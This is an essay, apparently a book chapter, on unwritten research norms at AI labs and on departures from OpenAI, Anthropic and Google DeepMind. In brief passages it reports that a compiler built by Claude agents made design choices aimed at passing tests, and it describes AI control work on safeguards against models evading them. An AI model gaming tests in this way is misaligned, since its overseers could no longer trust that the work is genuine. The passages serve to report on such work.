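Sholto Douglas, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that companies wanted to be sure they had the right method before paying for a large run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Patel had asked why they were spending only about $1 million on it when they spent hundreds of millions on the earlier stage of training. Douglas compared the decision to a space mission that should wait for better technology, because a faster ship launched later could arrive first.

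How much evidence researchers need also depends on whether they can correct a mistake. Douglas explained that researchers can add abilities to a model gradually through reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the earlier stage, an error discovered halfway through may have ruined the run.

The more a training run costs, the more testing it can justify. Suppose a run costs $100 million and has a 30% chance of being made worthless by a flaw in the method. Starting immediately would waste $30 million on average. Ignoring delay and false alarms, spending $1 million on further tests would be worthwhile if they had more than about a 3% chance (1 ÷ 30) of catching the flaw when it is there. A $10,000 experiment with the same chance of failure would waste only $3,000 on average, so it would make no sense to spend $1 million on tests first.

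Outside scientists need to know what the researchers did, and ideally they need the code, data and model as well. Code can reveal problems that test results alone cannot. In February 2026, Carlini described how several copies of Claude had together built a C compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. Chris Lattner, who has designed widely used compilers, read the code and published a review. He was generally impressed, but he noticed that several design choices seemed aimed at passing tests instead of working well on programs in general.

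Even an honest paper leaves out much of what its authors know. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* recommends reducing a project to a few specific claims, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. A colleague at the company can ask about a failed experiment that the paper omits, or look at the original data, so staff may have good reason to act on a result that outsiders find unconvincing.

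Conversely, a student might publish an attack on a small, freely available model, with code that anyone can run. Outside scientists could check her result in an afternoon, but a company would want to know whether the attack worked on its own much larger model before changing a product.

Publication review can make a company's public record misleading even when every paper in it is sound. Suppose researchers carefully compare their company's model with a rival's on ten tasks, and each model wins five. If the company publishes only the comparisons it won, outsiders will see five sound papers and conclude that its model is consistently better. They could repeat every published experiment and get the same results. Staff could use all ten comparisons to decide what to improve. Carlini objected to what DeepMind let his colleagues tell other people, which does not imply that they were careless scientists.

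### Geoffrey Irving and the assumptions labs share

Comparing two labs can reveal only how they differ. If every lab encourages researchers to prefer the same kinds of project, someone who moves between them may never notice the preference. Geoffrey Irving had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind when he left in December 2023 to join Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. He later decided that he had taken for granted one of the assumptions the labs shared.

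In *Reflections on AISI*, a researcher recalls that he joined the institute thinking he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. Most of the safety work he wanted to do seemed to him to belong in an AI company, which could provide the newest models and run large-scale experiments. After about two years at the institute, he called this view "a bad take" and said that, put uncharitably, he had been wearing his "AI lab blinders".

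Irving still thinks that companies are the easiest place to do some research, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the most capable models. But he objects that people in companies can easily come to regard this research as the important part of the field. He also blamed cultural preferences and some groupthink for keeping the companies' safety work within a fairly narrow range of strategies. A newcomer whose colleagues are more excited by experiments on the newest model may learn to propose those and stop thinking about other approaches, even if no manager forbids them.

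The institute's work on AI control gives Irving's argument some support. AI control is the study of safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. When the institute began this work, no developer had such safeguards, so its researchers simulated them and tried to break them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring systems of this kind. The researchers were able to start useful work before the companies had anything for them to test, though Irving does not claim that the institute caused the companies to introduce these systems.

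Irving had an interest in believing that independent research matters, because he was about to leave the institute, for family reasons, and start a nonprofit that would do it. But he was also admitting that he had misjudged the question when he left DeepMind. Roger, writing from inside Anthropic, also played down the value of private access to the newest models. Carlini, by contrast, chose a company that trains large models over a nonprofit. His reason was specific to his work: he wanted to change models before their release and thought he could do this better from inside.

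## What Anthropic's founders say about leaving OpenAI

Carlini and Irving each moved to an employer whose expectations were closer to their own. The people who began leaving OpenAI in December 2020 instead founded Anthropic, so they had to decide which of their expectations to write down. They have explained the move many times, but mostly while running a competitor to OpenAI.

### Who left, and in what order

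On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. Staff had heard the news at a meeting earlier that month. The company said "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project with him, but did not name them.

Outsiders pieced together who else was leaving OpenAI. In an online discussion from the time, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, commenters noted that Jack Clark and Chris Olah had announced their departures on Twitter. Others soon added Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann. Going by LinkedIn profiles, Daniela Amodei left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. Paul Christiano, who led a safety team, also left around then but did not join the others.

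Daniela Amodei has said that seven people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic together at the start of 2021. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, counts 14 people who eventually followed her brother Dario there.

Jared Kaplan had been a physics professor for about six years before he turned to AI. Dario Amodei had trained in physics and neuroscience and worked as a postdoc before joining Baidu and then Google. Olah met both men when he was 19 and later sat next to Amodei at Google Brain. Others had never had an academic career. Daniela Amodei came from the payments company Stripe, Clark from journalism and Brown from startups. By 2020 most of the group had spent years in companies, so their complaints about OpenAI were not simply those of academics new to corporate life.

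### An older norm against ambition

Some of the founders had disliked an unwritten norm of AI research well before the split. In a conversation among its co-founders that Anthropic released in December 2024, one who had come from physics recalled that AI researchers seemed "psychologically damaged" by the AI winter, when funding and interest collapsed after the field promised too much. He had the impression that ambitious ideas were "very disallowed". Another founder said that in 2014 researchers just couldn't say some things. He blamed universities for becoming risk-averse and thought companies' AI groups had copied them.

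This made it hard to discuss safety. Anyone worried about very powerful AI had to believe it was possible, and colleagues could dismiss that belief as arrogance. One founder pointed out that caution can mean taking possible harms seriously, but that among AI researchers it had come to mean not taking any idea too seriously.

Amodei and Olah dealt with this norm at Google when they worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that connected worries about AI to the machine learning of the time. One of them talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. The group looked for problems that others would accept as reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and recruited credible co-authors from several institutions. No rule required any of this. The same founder later thought that the choice of problems had not held up well, but that the paper had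 built a consensus that safety was worth taking seriously.

At OpenAI the group could be as ambitious as it liked. Its members built GPT-2 and GPT-3 and did much of the early work on scaling laws, which they began within the safety team because they thought forecasting progress would get people to take safety seriously. They left because they disagreed with their colleagues about how to build and release powerful AI and who should decide, not because their colleagues doubted that AI would become powerful.

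### Polite explanations, 2020 to 2023

In its announcement, OpenAI said the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Neither Sam Altman, the chief executive, nor Amodei mentioned a quarrel. Altman thanked Amodei and said he looked forward to years of collaboration. Amodei told staff he was proud of their work and that everyone shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks.

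In the same announcement, OpenAI named Mira Murati senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, and Altman called making AI safer a company-wide priority and a key part of her job. Murati said that using the models carefully in products would give OpenAI experience with safe deployment. On OpenAI's view, then, a safety researcher should expect to work closely with the people launching products and to learn from the launches.

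The Amodei siblings gave a long account in a March 2022 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*. Daniela said the seven had wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed closely about AI research and safety. Dario described the bet as scaling plus safety. He said they had been making it inside a larger organization and came to want one that could make every strategic decision with that bet in mind.

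By this account, the founders and OpenAI had different expectations about ownership. A research group inside a company can run its own experiments without controlling the decisions they depend on, such as how much computing power it gets or when a model goes on sale. Dario used computing power to illustrate why a common purpose matters, saying that colleagues with different research agendas fight over the machines. The closest he came to criticizing a former employer was saying that he had not seen trust and common purpose work so well anywhere before.

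He was slightly more personal in July 2023, when he told Fortune (2023) that a group within OpenAI had come to believe strongly in two ideas after making GPT-2 and GPT-3. Contrary Research quotes a longer version of the answer, in which he added that they "really trusted each other". He was still talking about trust among the people who left, and did not say they distrusted anyone who stayed.

Both sides had reasons to be polite in these years. Altman needed to reassure OpenAI's remaining staff, and Anthropic, with about 35 employees in March 2022, was recruiting from a small field where people knew one another. The lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that nobody had any.

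OpenAI's forecast about products may have fairly described what some of the group wanted, even though Anthropic now sells many products. In the 2024 conversation, one founder said he had joined OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where he could focus on safety. He had been reluctant to leave, partly because he was not sure the world needed another AI lab. When he did leave, he argued for a long time that the new organization should also be a nonprofit and do only safety research. He gave way because the group had to be honest about its constraints, and another founder mentioned how much capital the work now needed.

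His account is more useful than most because he admitted he had been reluctant. Several founders in the same conversation described leaving as a duty they all felt, and they may have been playing down doubts they had at the time. He still thought the decision had turned out to be right, though he said so in a video made by the company he helped found.

### Trust in leaders

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amodei denied the popular explanations that the group had left OpenAI because of its deal with Microsoft or because they disliked selling the technology. He had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He cared about how a company commercialized its technology. He wanted it to be cautious, straightforward and honest, and he wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting".

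He then said that arguing with someone else's vision, especially your boss's, is "incredibly unproductive," a view an academic might find surprising. He thought it was better to leave with people you trust and run what he called a clean experiment. In what he calls a race to the top, other companies would copy the new company's practices if it did well, and would change more than they would have after any number of internal arguments.

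Scientists are supposed to keep arguing until the evidence settles a dispute. Amodei's advice to leave instead may still be sensible, because a dispute about what a company should value is hard to settle with data. But he gave it four years after leaving, when his own departure had turned out very well. Someone who left to found a lab that failed might see more merit in staying to argue.

By June 2026 he had become blunter. In a Bloomberg interview that Business Today (2026) reported, he said there was no point in arguing with people if he neither shared their vision nor trusted them. A summary attached to a transcript of the interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), lists distrust and dishonesty among his reasons for leaving.

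A reader might suspect that Amodei's explanation changed because his interests did. In March 2026 Keach Hagey, a biographer of Altman, investigated the split for The Wall Street Journal. In her article, carried by To Vima, she reports that people inside Anthropic cast the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and that Amodei has compared those rivals to tobacco companies. This strategy works better when OpenAI's leaders seem untrustworthy. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Click2Houston (2026).

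### Amodei's notes on the Microsoft deal

Amodei's notes about OpenAI make it less likely that his distrust arose only later. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported on the notes in The New Yorker in April 2026, along with memos by Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who left in 2024. The journalists called the documents an accumulation of "alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

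The notes describe in detail a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, its public statement of principles. Under the clause, OpenAI would stop competing with another developer that came closer to building AGI safely and give that developer its resources. Keeping this clause was Amodei's top safety demand when OpenAI negotiated Microsoft's investment in 2019, as Tech Brew also reports.

*OpenAI #16*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes an account of what happened next. Altman agreed to the demand. In June, with the deal about to close, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. OpenAI could still promise to join forces with a safer rival, but it would need Microsoft's permission to keep the promise. Amodei later said that this one term had betrayed 80% of the charter. When he challenged Altman about it, Altman told him the deal contained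 no such term. Amodei then read out the passage and got another colleague to confirm that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

OpenAI had a written charter, but it had not written down how binding its leaders considered the charter when a large investment was at stake. Amodei evidently expected them to treat it as a firm limit. An executive who saw it as a statement of intentions could have accepted Microsoft's term without feeling he had betrayed anything, though that would not excuse denying that the term was there.

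The notes also complicate what Amodei told Fridman. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* copies out a 2021 press report in which two people familiar with the split said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion. Amodei later denied that the deal was the reason. Both statements could be true if he accepted the investment but lost confidence in Altman over how Altman handled it, and Amodei told Fridman that there had been many questions about exactly how to do the deal. But his denial leaves out that he had once thought a term of the deal betrayed most of the charter.

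### Quarrels over credit, and Altman's answer

Hagey also found personal reasons for the split. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* reports that she found plenty of evidence that the group left over safety, but also a history of slights and power struggles, especially between Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya adds that the executives fought bitterly over the company's main language model project.

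Hvylya retells a scene in which Altman summoned both siblings and accused them of scheming against him by getting colleagues to complain to the board. They brought in another executive, who knew nothing about it. Altman then denied making the accusation, and the siblings started shouting at him. Amodei's notes describe what appears to be the same meeting, so the two articles may both depend on the siblings' memory of it.

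In their interviews from 2022 to 2024, the founders don't dwell on who got credit for what. Few people would volunteer that they left a job partly because they felt overlooked, and founders who are recruiting have even less reason to. But credit was probably hard to separate from safety. Whoever controlled the language model project could also influence how carefully OpenAI tested and released its models, so a fight over the project could have been about status, principle or both.

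In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He accepted that business associates had called him deceptive, but disagreed with witnesses who described him that way. One of those witnesses was Murati, whom he had given responsibility for safety in 2020. She testified that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her testimony concerned her own experience, so it supports Amodei's view of Altman's character but doesn't confirm any particular event in Amodei's notes.

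KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the case was about Musk's claims over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. It did not settle why Anthropic's founders left.

One witness, OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam, gave evidence of how staff treated dissent in the company's early years. He testified that he had called Musk's rushed approach to AI unsafe and "reckless", and that Musk had snapped and called him a jackass. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Amodei and another colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a trophy with a golden jackass on it, engraved "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

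The trophy is a small example of colleagues using approval to enforce an unwritten norm. Anyone who saw it would have learned that some senior people admired a researcher for challenging a powerful founder. OpenAI's lawyers showed it in court because it made Musk look careless about safety. Musk's lawyers questioned Achiam about his financial interest in OpenAI, but the engraving at least dates from before the split. Achiam did not go to Anthropic, which suggests people could share Amodei's expectations about candor and safety and still think OpenAI was the right place to act on them.

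### What the founders wrote down

For about its first two years, Anthropic seems to have relied more on people knowing each other than on documents. In March 2022, Daniela Amodei said that everyone had lunch together and that researchers and engineers often programmed in pairs. Employees ran short courses for colleagues, including versions for the operations and policy teams. New people had plenty of chances to see how others worked.

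The founders' most important written norm, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, began with a discussion between Dario Amodei and Christiano in late 2022. They discussed whether a company should at some point stop making larger models until it had solved certain safety problems. A single stopping point seemed arbitrary, so they considered a series of thresholds. At each one, the company would have to test whether a model had become dangerous and strengthen its safeguards before going further. They thought other companies would be more likely to adopt the idea if it came from an outsider, so Christiano developed it independently. Anthropic announced its own version within a month or two of his.

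One founder called the policy Anthropic's "holy document" and compared it to the US Constitution. Another said it enforced agreement because it would block the plans of any team that did not share the company's safety values, and the team's members would have to "get with the program or it doesn't work out". At OpenAI, Amodei had relied on a charter and on Altman's word. In 2024, the founders described Anthropic's policy as meant to affect ordinary product planning, so staff would find out early if leaders stopped following it.

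Some founders found the policy harder to apply than they had expected. One said there was a large gray area between clearly safe and clearly dangerous models. The company rewrote the document because its tone had become too technocratic and even a little adversarial. Daniela Amodei wanted any employee to be able to read it and notice a problem, much as a factory worker might notice that a seat belt doesn't connect properly.

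The founders also learned to make fewer promises and keep more of them. They did not link this to the OpenAI charter, but it would be a natural conclusion for people who thought their last employer had broken its most important promise.

Dario Amodei has also stated his expectations about candor. According to Fortune (2026), he told an interviewer that he tries to be "unfiltered" with employees and to avoid "corpo speak", the defensive language he thinks companies often need in public. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* that he spends about 40% of his time on the company's culture and gives staff a talk every two weeks, which they call a "vision quest". A newcomer therefore hears from the chief executive what he thinks is going wrong. But he is describing how openly he talks to employees, and it is harder to get them to talk that openly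 to him.

### What they left to judgment

Amodei prefers to hire people who already share the company's mission, so that it needs fewer rules. He told Fridman that he would rather have 100 very capable people who shared the mission than 1,000 people of whom only 200 did. In the larger company, people would not fully trust one another, and managers would have to add procedures and settle political battles. Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to more than 900 during 2024, and he said it had slowed its hiring to stay selective.

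The founders trusted each other because many had worked together for years, some for more than a decade. A researcher hired from a university has no such history with them, so interviewers have to decide in a few hours whether to trust her. Much of what they are looking for is unwritten, and she may not know what it is. If they turn her down, she probably won't find out whether they doubted her research or her commitment to the mission.

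It is also unclear what counts as politics. In the 2024 conversation, one founder said that Anthropic's staff had something like an allergic reaction to it, while acknowledging that founders see the company from an unusual position. Everyone might agree that a manager who hides information to win more computing power is playing politics. The label is harder to apply to a researcher who thinks a model is unsafe and asks five colleagues to raise the matter with the board. People who agreed with the researcher would call this candor, but Altman allegedly accused the Amodeis of doing much the same thing at OpenAI.

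The founders described the kind of disagreement they like, in which everyone weighs the same trade-offs instead of leaving the leaders to choose between rival departments. They praised Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's head of product, for giving safety reasons not to ship a product yet, and safety researchers for caring whether their work was practical for customers. People who accept the company's overall plan can argue freely under this norm, as Carlini did when he opposed releasing Mythos. It is less useful to someone who rejects the plan itself. Amodei would presumably advise such a person to leave, which is what Yao did over Anthropic's statements about China.

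## Resignation statements since the Superalignment departures of 2024

Dario Amodei took years to say publicly that distrust was one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI on May 14, 2024, and published his complaints three days later. Since then, researchers have publicly explained their departures from all three leading labs. They wrote while their memories were fresh, but most hoped to change something and probably chose the complaints most likely to persuade.

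Some of these resignation statements describe an expectation that the writer discovered on the job. Others protest the company's change to a policy that the writer had understood, and these are less useful for studying unwritten norms.

### A pledge of computing power

Leike led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), they gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. Existing methods relied on people to judge a model's behavior, which they could not reliably do for a system much smarter than they were. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, check it for hidden faults, and then run it on a vast scale to continue the work. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to confirm that its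 tests caught them.

This plan needed many chips, so OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike called this "not a small amount" at the time, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power was ambiguous. It covered a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more chips. OpenAI also dedicated the computing power to the problem of superalignment, not specifically to the new team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said there was never a clear way to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips, for example, the team might have expected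 to use 2,000 of them every year, or only 500 if the company meant 5% a year for four years. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of the total in the fourth year, the team might have started with 100 or 200.

About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. This alone does not prove that OpenAI broke its word, because on the slower schedules the team would not have been due that much by May 2024. Stronger evidence comes from the sources' claim that executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, even though its total was still far below the promised level. Researchers could make such requests between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of its computing budget. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back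 its more ambitious ideas.

A researcher from a university could easily overestimate how firm a company's promise of computing power was, because a professor who wins a three-year grant can usually plan on spending it. Leike's team had a public promise from its own company but still had to compete for chips every quarter with teams that needed them for products.

Kahn's sources said that Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been the only member of the Superalignment team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its computing power. In November 2023 he and other OpenAI board members voted to dismiss Sam Altman, and Sutskever gave him the news. Staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" taking part, and the company rehired Altman. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, though he did not formally leave OpenAI until May 2024. Five of Kahn's sources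 said that the team's shortage of computing power grew worse after the board crisis. Another said that the shortage had existed from the start, in which case even Sutskever's support had not been enough.

### Leike's thread and OpenAI's reply

Leike's first announcement was just "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). He gave his reasons in a thread on X on May 17. The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. Its roughly 25 remaining members learned that the company was moving them to other groups.

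In the thread, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought the company had once given safety more attention, and he had expected that to continue. The processes may have included written rules, but culture is what colleagues treat as important when no rule tells them what to do.

Leike also wrote that for several months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. This describes resistance rather than a ban, but resistance can be enough to make a project fail. If an experiment needs 500 chips for a month and the team gets 50, the work takes ten months, and by then the model it was meant to test may be obsolete. Leike's "sometimes" is milder than the routine refusals that Kahn's anonymous sources described, perhaps because he was writing under his own name.

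Aaronson, who spent his leave with the Superalignment team, thought almost everyone at OpenAI sincerely believed in its mission. He and Leike could both be right, because an executive who cares about safety may still allocate chips to a product with a launch date instead of safety research.

Altman and Greg Brockman answered the next day, thanking Leike and writing that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a day-by-day record of these events, says their reply "doesn't really say anything". But it does show a disagreement about rigor. Altman and Brockman wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing", which Kahn took to mean giving much more weight to tests of models under development than to theories about controlling future ones. The Superalignment team was trying to produce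 evidence about systems that nobody had built yet, so its members could do careful work by their own standards and still have nothing a manager could use to decide whether next month's model was safe.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the computing power, and neither did Mira Murati, who helped make the decisions, or Bob McGrew, the vice president who the sources said told the team about them. The case that OpenAI neglected the pledge therefore rests on anonymous sources who largely agree with one another and with Leike. The company has given no figures to check their accounts against.

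Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Leike and Sutskever had credited as a contributor to the team's announcement, had already left. Fortune wrote that OpenAI had "reportedly fired" him for leaking information. The remaining staff can learn more about the limits of candor from a dismissal than from a resignation, but only if they know what the person shared and with whom. Cautious employees who know only that a safety researcher lost his job over a leak may stop showing outsiders even drafts that the rules allow them to share.

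### Publishing research on risk

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect". He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

A chilling effect is hard to document because it keeps papers from being written. A new researcher might find no rule against discussing a risk, then watch a colleague's draft go through four rounds of comments from people who deal with the press and legislators. She may then choose a different topic without being told to. Goldman's article gives no example of a paper that OpenAI's staff blocked or abandoned, so readers must rely on Kokotajlo's general impression.

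Miles Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy. He came to the company from academia, with a doctorate from Arizona State University and a postdoctoral post at Oxford, and stayed for more than six years. By October 2024 he was advising OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he said he had not always agreed with OpenAI's position on publication review, and that although it was reasonable for companies to have some limits, these had "become too much" for him.

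Brundage said he could not publish on all the topics he cared about because OpenAI had become so prominent and people reviewed its publications from so many angles. This would be a particular problem in policy research. Few readers will take a professor's paper arguing that governments should license large AI models as the university's position, but if an OpenAI researcher writes the same paper, legislators may think the company supports licensing. The company's lobbying staff therefore have an obvious reason to read it first. Brundage and Kokotajlo may well have been describing the same reviews, though Brundage attributed them to OpenAI's prominence and Kokotajlo blamed lobbyists.

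Brundage also expected to share his findings at a very different speed from what was possible in industry, and the context suggests he meant faster. If so, a lab that can launch a product in seven weeks may still be slow to publish a policy paper.

Fortune (2024) summarized Brundage's post as describing "increasingly restrictive limits" on his published work. This is a fair inference, but it makes him sound more accusing than he was. Someone who read only the news report might miss that he had helped write the rules and still thought most people with the chance to work at OpenAI should take it.

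He had some reasons to be mild. He thanked Altman, among many others, for comments on earlier drafts. OpenAI had also offered his next organization money, credits for using its models and early access to new ones. It promised not to review the resulting work before publication, but he had not yet decided whether to accept, because accepting might compromise his independence or make people doubt it. Yet he also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Apparently, senior staff could make some alarming statements about the company if its leaders already agreed with them.

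Kokotajlo thought that majority opinion and incentives shaped which views seemed reasonable to staff, so he was not surprised that each company concluded that winning the race to AGI would be good for humanity. This resembles what Irving called his "AI lab blinders". A newcomer could adopt such a view over a year of lunches and meetings without anyone trying to persuade her.

Kokotajlo also thought that OpenAI had betrayed "the plan that we had as of 2022". He meant an effort, at OpenAI and across the industry, to measure the long-term risks of AGI, get companies to make voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds, and then use the results as a template for laws. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated the most powerful models. Kokotajlo seems to have relied on an understanding among colleagues that the company's leaders may never have considered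 binding. The leaders may also have supported regulation in general but disliked this bill, although Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders wrote that OpenAI's objections did not seem to be in good faith.

Distrust of leaders and objections to policy can be separate reasons for leaving. Kokotajlo told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leadership. Another former employee wrote in an online discussion that untrustworthy leaders had been a significant factor in leaving, but bad safety policies had not. A new policy document would not have persuaded such a person to stay, because the doubt was about whether the leaders would follow it.

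### Advice to the colleagues left behind

When Brundage left, OpenAI moved most of his team to other groups. According to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*, he urged colleagues as he left to speak their minds and raise concerns inside the company. He wrote in his post that culture matters especially at frontier labs because regulation leaves so many decisions to the people who work there.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, resigned soon afterward and later published the farewell message she had posted on Slack. She had joined OpenAI in 2021 to help set up safety policies for outside developers using its models, and later worked on questions such as whether AI systems might be conscious. She was glad the company had supported what she called "neglected, slightly weird" policy research, but once the team was gone, she could not see a place to continue it.

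At OpenAI, Campbell's kind of research seems to have depended on a particular group of people who thought it worth doing. Reassigning the group was enough to end the research, so the company did not need to forbid it.

Campbell advised her colleagues to remember that the mission was more than building AGI, to consider that current safety methods might fail for much stronger systems, to try to say true things even when these were inconvenient, and to treat what they were building as more than "just another tech product". She said that some changes over the previous year had unsettled her, and her advice may show which norms she thought were weakening. But anyone leaving a job might give similar advice, and she gave no example of a colleague hiding something true.

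Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) reports that he felt unable to reconcile his work with his values. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, based largely on a Wall Street Journal interview with someone who left later, mentions a safety researcher who left that year to take up poetry and gave the same warning about a world in peril. These reports suggest a serious conflict, but a warning about the world does not show what colleagues expected of him, so his departure may not be evidence that Anthropic discouraged dissent or lowered its standards.

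### Protests against changed policies

The same week, Zoë Hitzig explained in a New York Times essay why she was leaving OpenAI. She objected to its plans for advertising. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on what they disclose could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knew how to understand or prevent. She also thought OpenAI might already be weakening its principles to keep people using the product longer.

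Most of this is Hitzig's disagreement with a business decision that outsiders could see. Only her suspicion about weakened principles concerns how staff make decisions. If employees designing a feature began to care more about how long people stayed than whether they found what they needed, a new norm might be forming before anyone wrote it into policy. She raised this only as a possibility, so her essay does not show that it happened.

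*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) contains both kinds of complaint. Alexander Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley before working as a research scientist at DeepMind. He describes spending months trying to stop Google from selling its AI to the Pentagon without binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google signed a deal in April 2026 allowing "any lawful government purpose".

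The policies at issue were written down. According to Turner's article for Transformer, Demis Hassabis has said that Google's 2014 agreement to buy DeepMind ruled out military use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 DeepMind pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In February 2025 Hassabis co-authored a post announcing new principles without these prohibitions. He later told an interviewer that nothing had changed, because the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replied that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later.

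Amodei and Altman seem to have had a similar disagreement over OpenAI's charter. Staff at both companies could read the promise but could not tell how firmly the leaders would keep it under pressure. Turner thought he could predict this from Google's past conduct and wrote a memo for senior colleagues arguing that the company would give in. They told him not to worry. When the deal came, he was surprised only by how weak its ethical terms were.

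Turner believed there were unwritten limits on how a research scientist may object. He pictured a "responsible" scientist as someone who posts a comment online and sends a worried message to a manager, but does not write to the chief executive. When he approached Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, Dean suggested emailing the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. Turner did, and none of them replied. But nobody seems to have punished him for writing, so he may have partly imposed the limit on himself.

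He was more careful in other ways. He thought it would be presumptuous for someone of his rank to send strategic advice to senior staff, so he posted it in a company discussion channel he knew some of them read. In February he called on Google there to stand with Anthropic, which was resisting the same demand from the Pentagon, and more than 125 people responded with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organizing through large internal channels, so he noted who had responded and wrote to them privately about a petition, which collected about 250 signatures within a day or two.

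A newcomer could not have learned this method from a handbook. The hearts let people show agreement at little risk and see that others shared their discomfort. Turner later used his posts to give colleagues a deniable way to hint that they might quit.

Turner also spent vacation days writing a 25-page proposal with contract terms and an oversight board. In April he messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says one of them passed him to junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him he would not hear back for months. He never learned of any decision, though he allows that there may have been a legitimate complication. He found out about the deal from a group chat at 11:45 one night, because the company had not announced it internally.

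By this account, Google DeepMind's staff could criticize the company's plans in front of colleagues and even in public. Fortune (2026) quoted several employees doing so after the deal, including Turner, who had not yet left. Their criticism had little visible effect on the contract. A company can easily allow criticism without giving critics influence over its decisions, which an academic used to winning arguments in seminars may not expect.

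According to a Bloomberg report that Turner cites, Google withdrew in February from a Pentagon competition to build technology for drone swarms after an internal ethics review. This weakens his case, because it means a formal process at Google could at least sometimes stop a military project. He also admits that readers cannot verify his accounts of private conversations, which he kept to a minimum even where more detail would have helped his argument.

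Turner thinks that even without the deal he would have stayed only a few more months, so it may have affected when he left more than whether he left. In a comment on *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he mentioned that on January 1, before the campaign began, he had recorded a forecast of whether he would leave that year. He had no job when he wrote the essay and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Yao had a new job waiting when he criticized Anthropic, and his criticism was much shorter than Turner's.

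### Coxon's comparison of two labs

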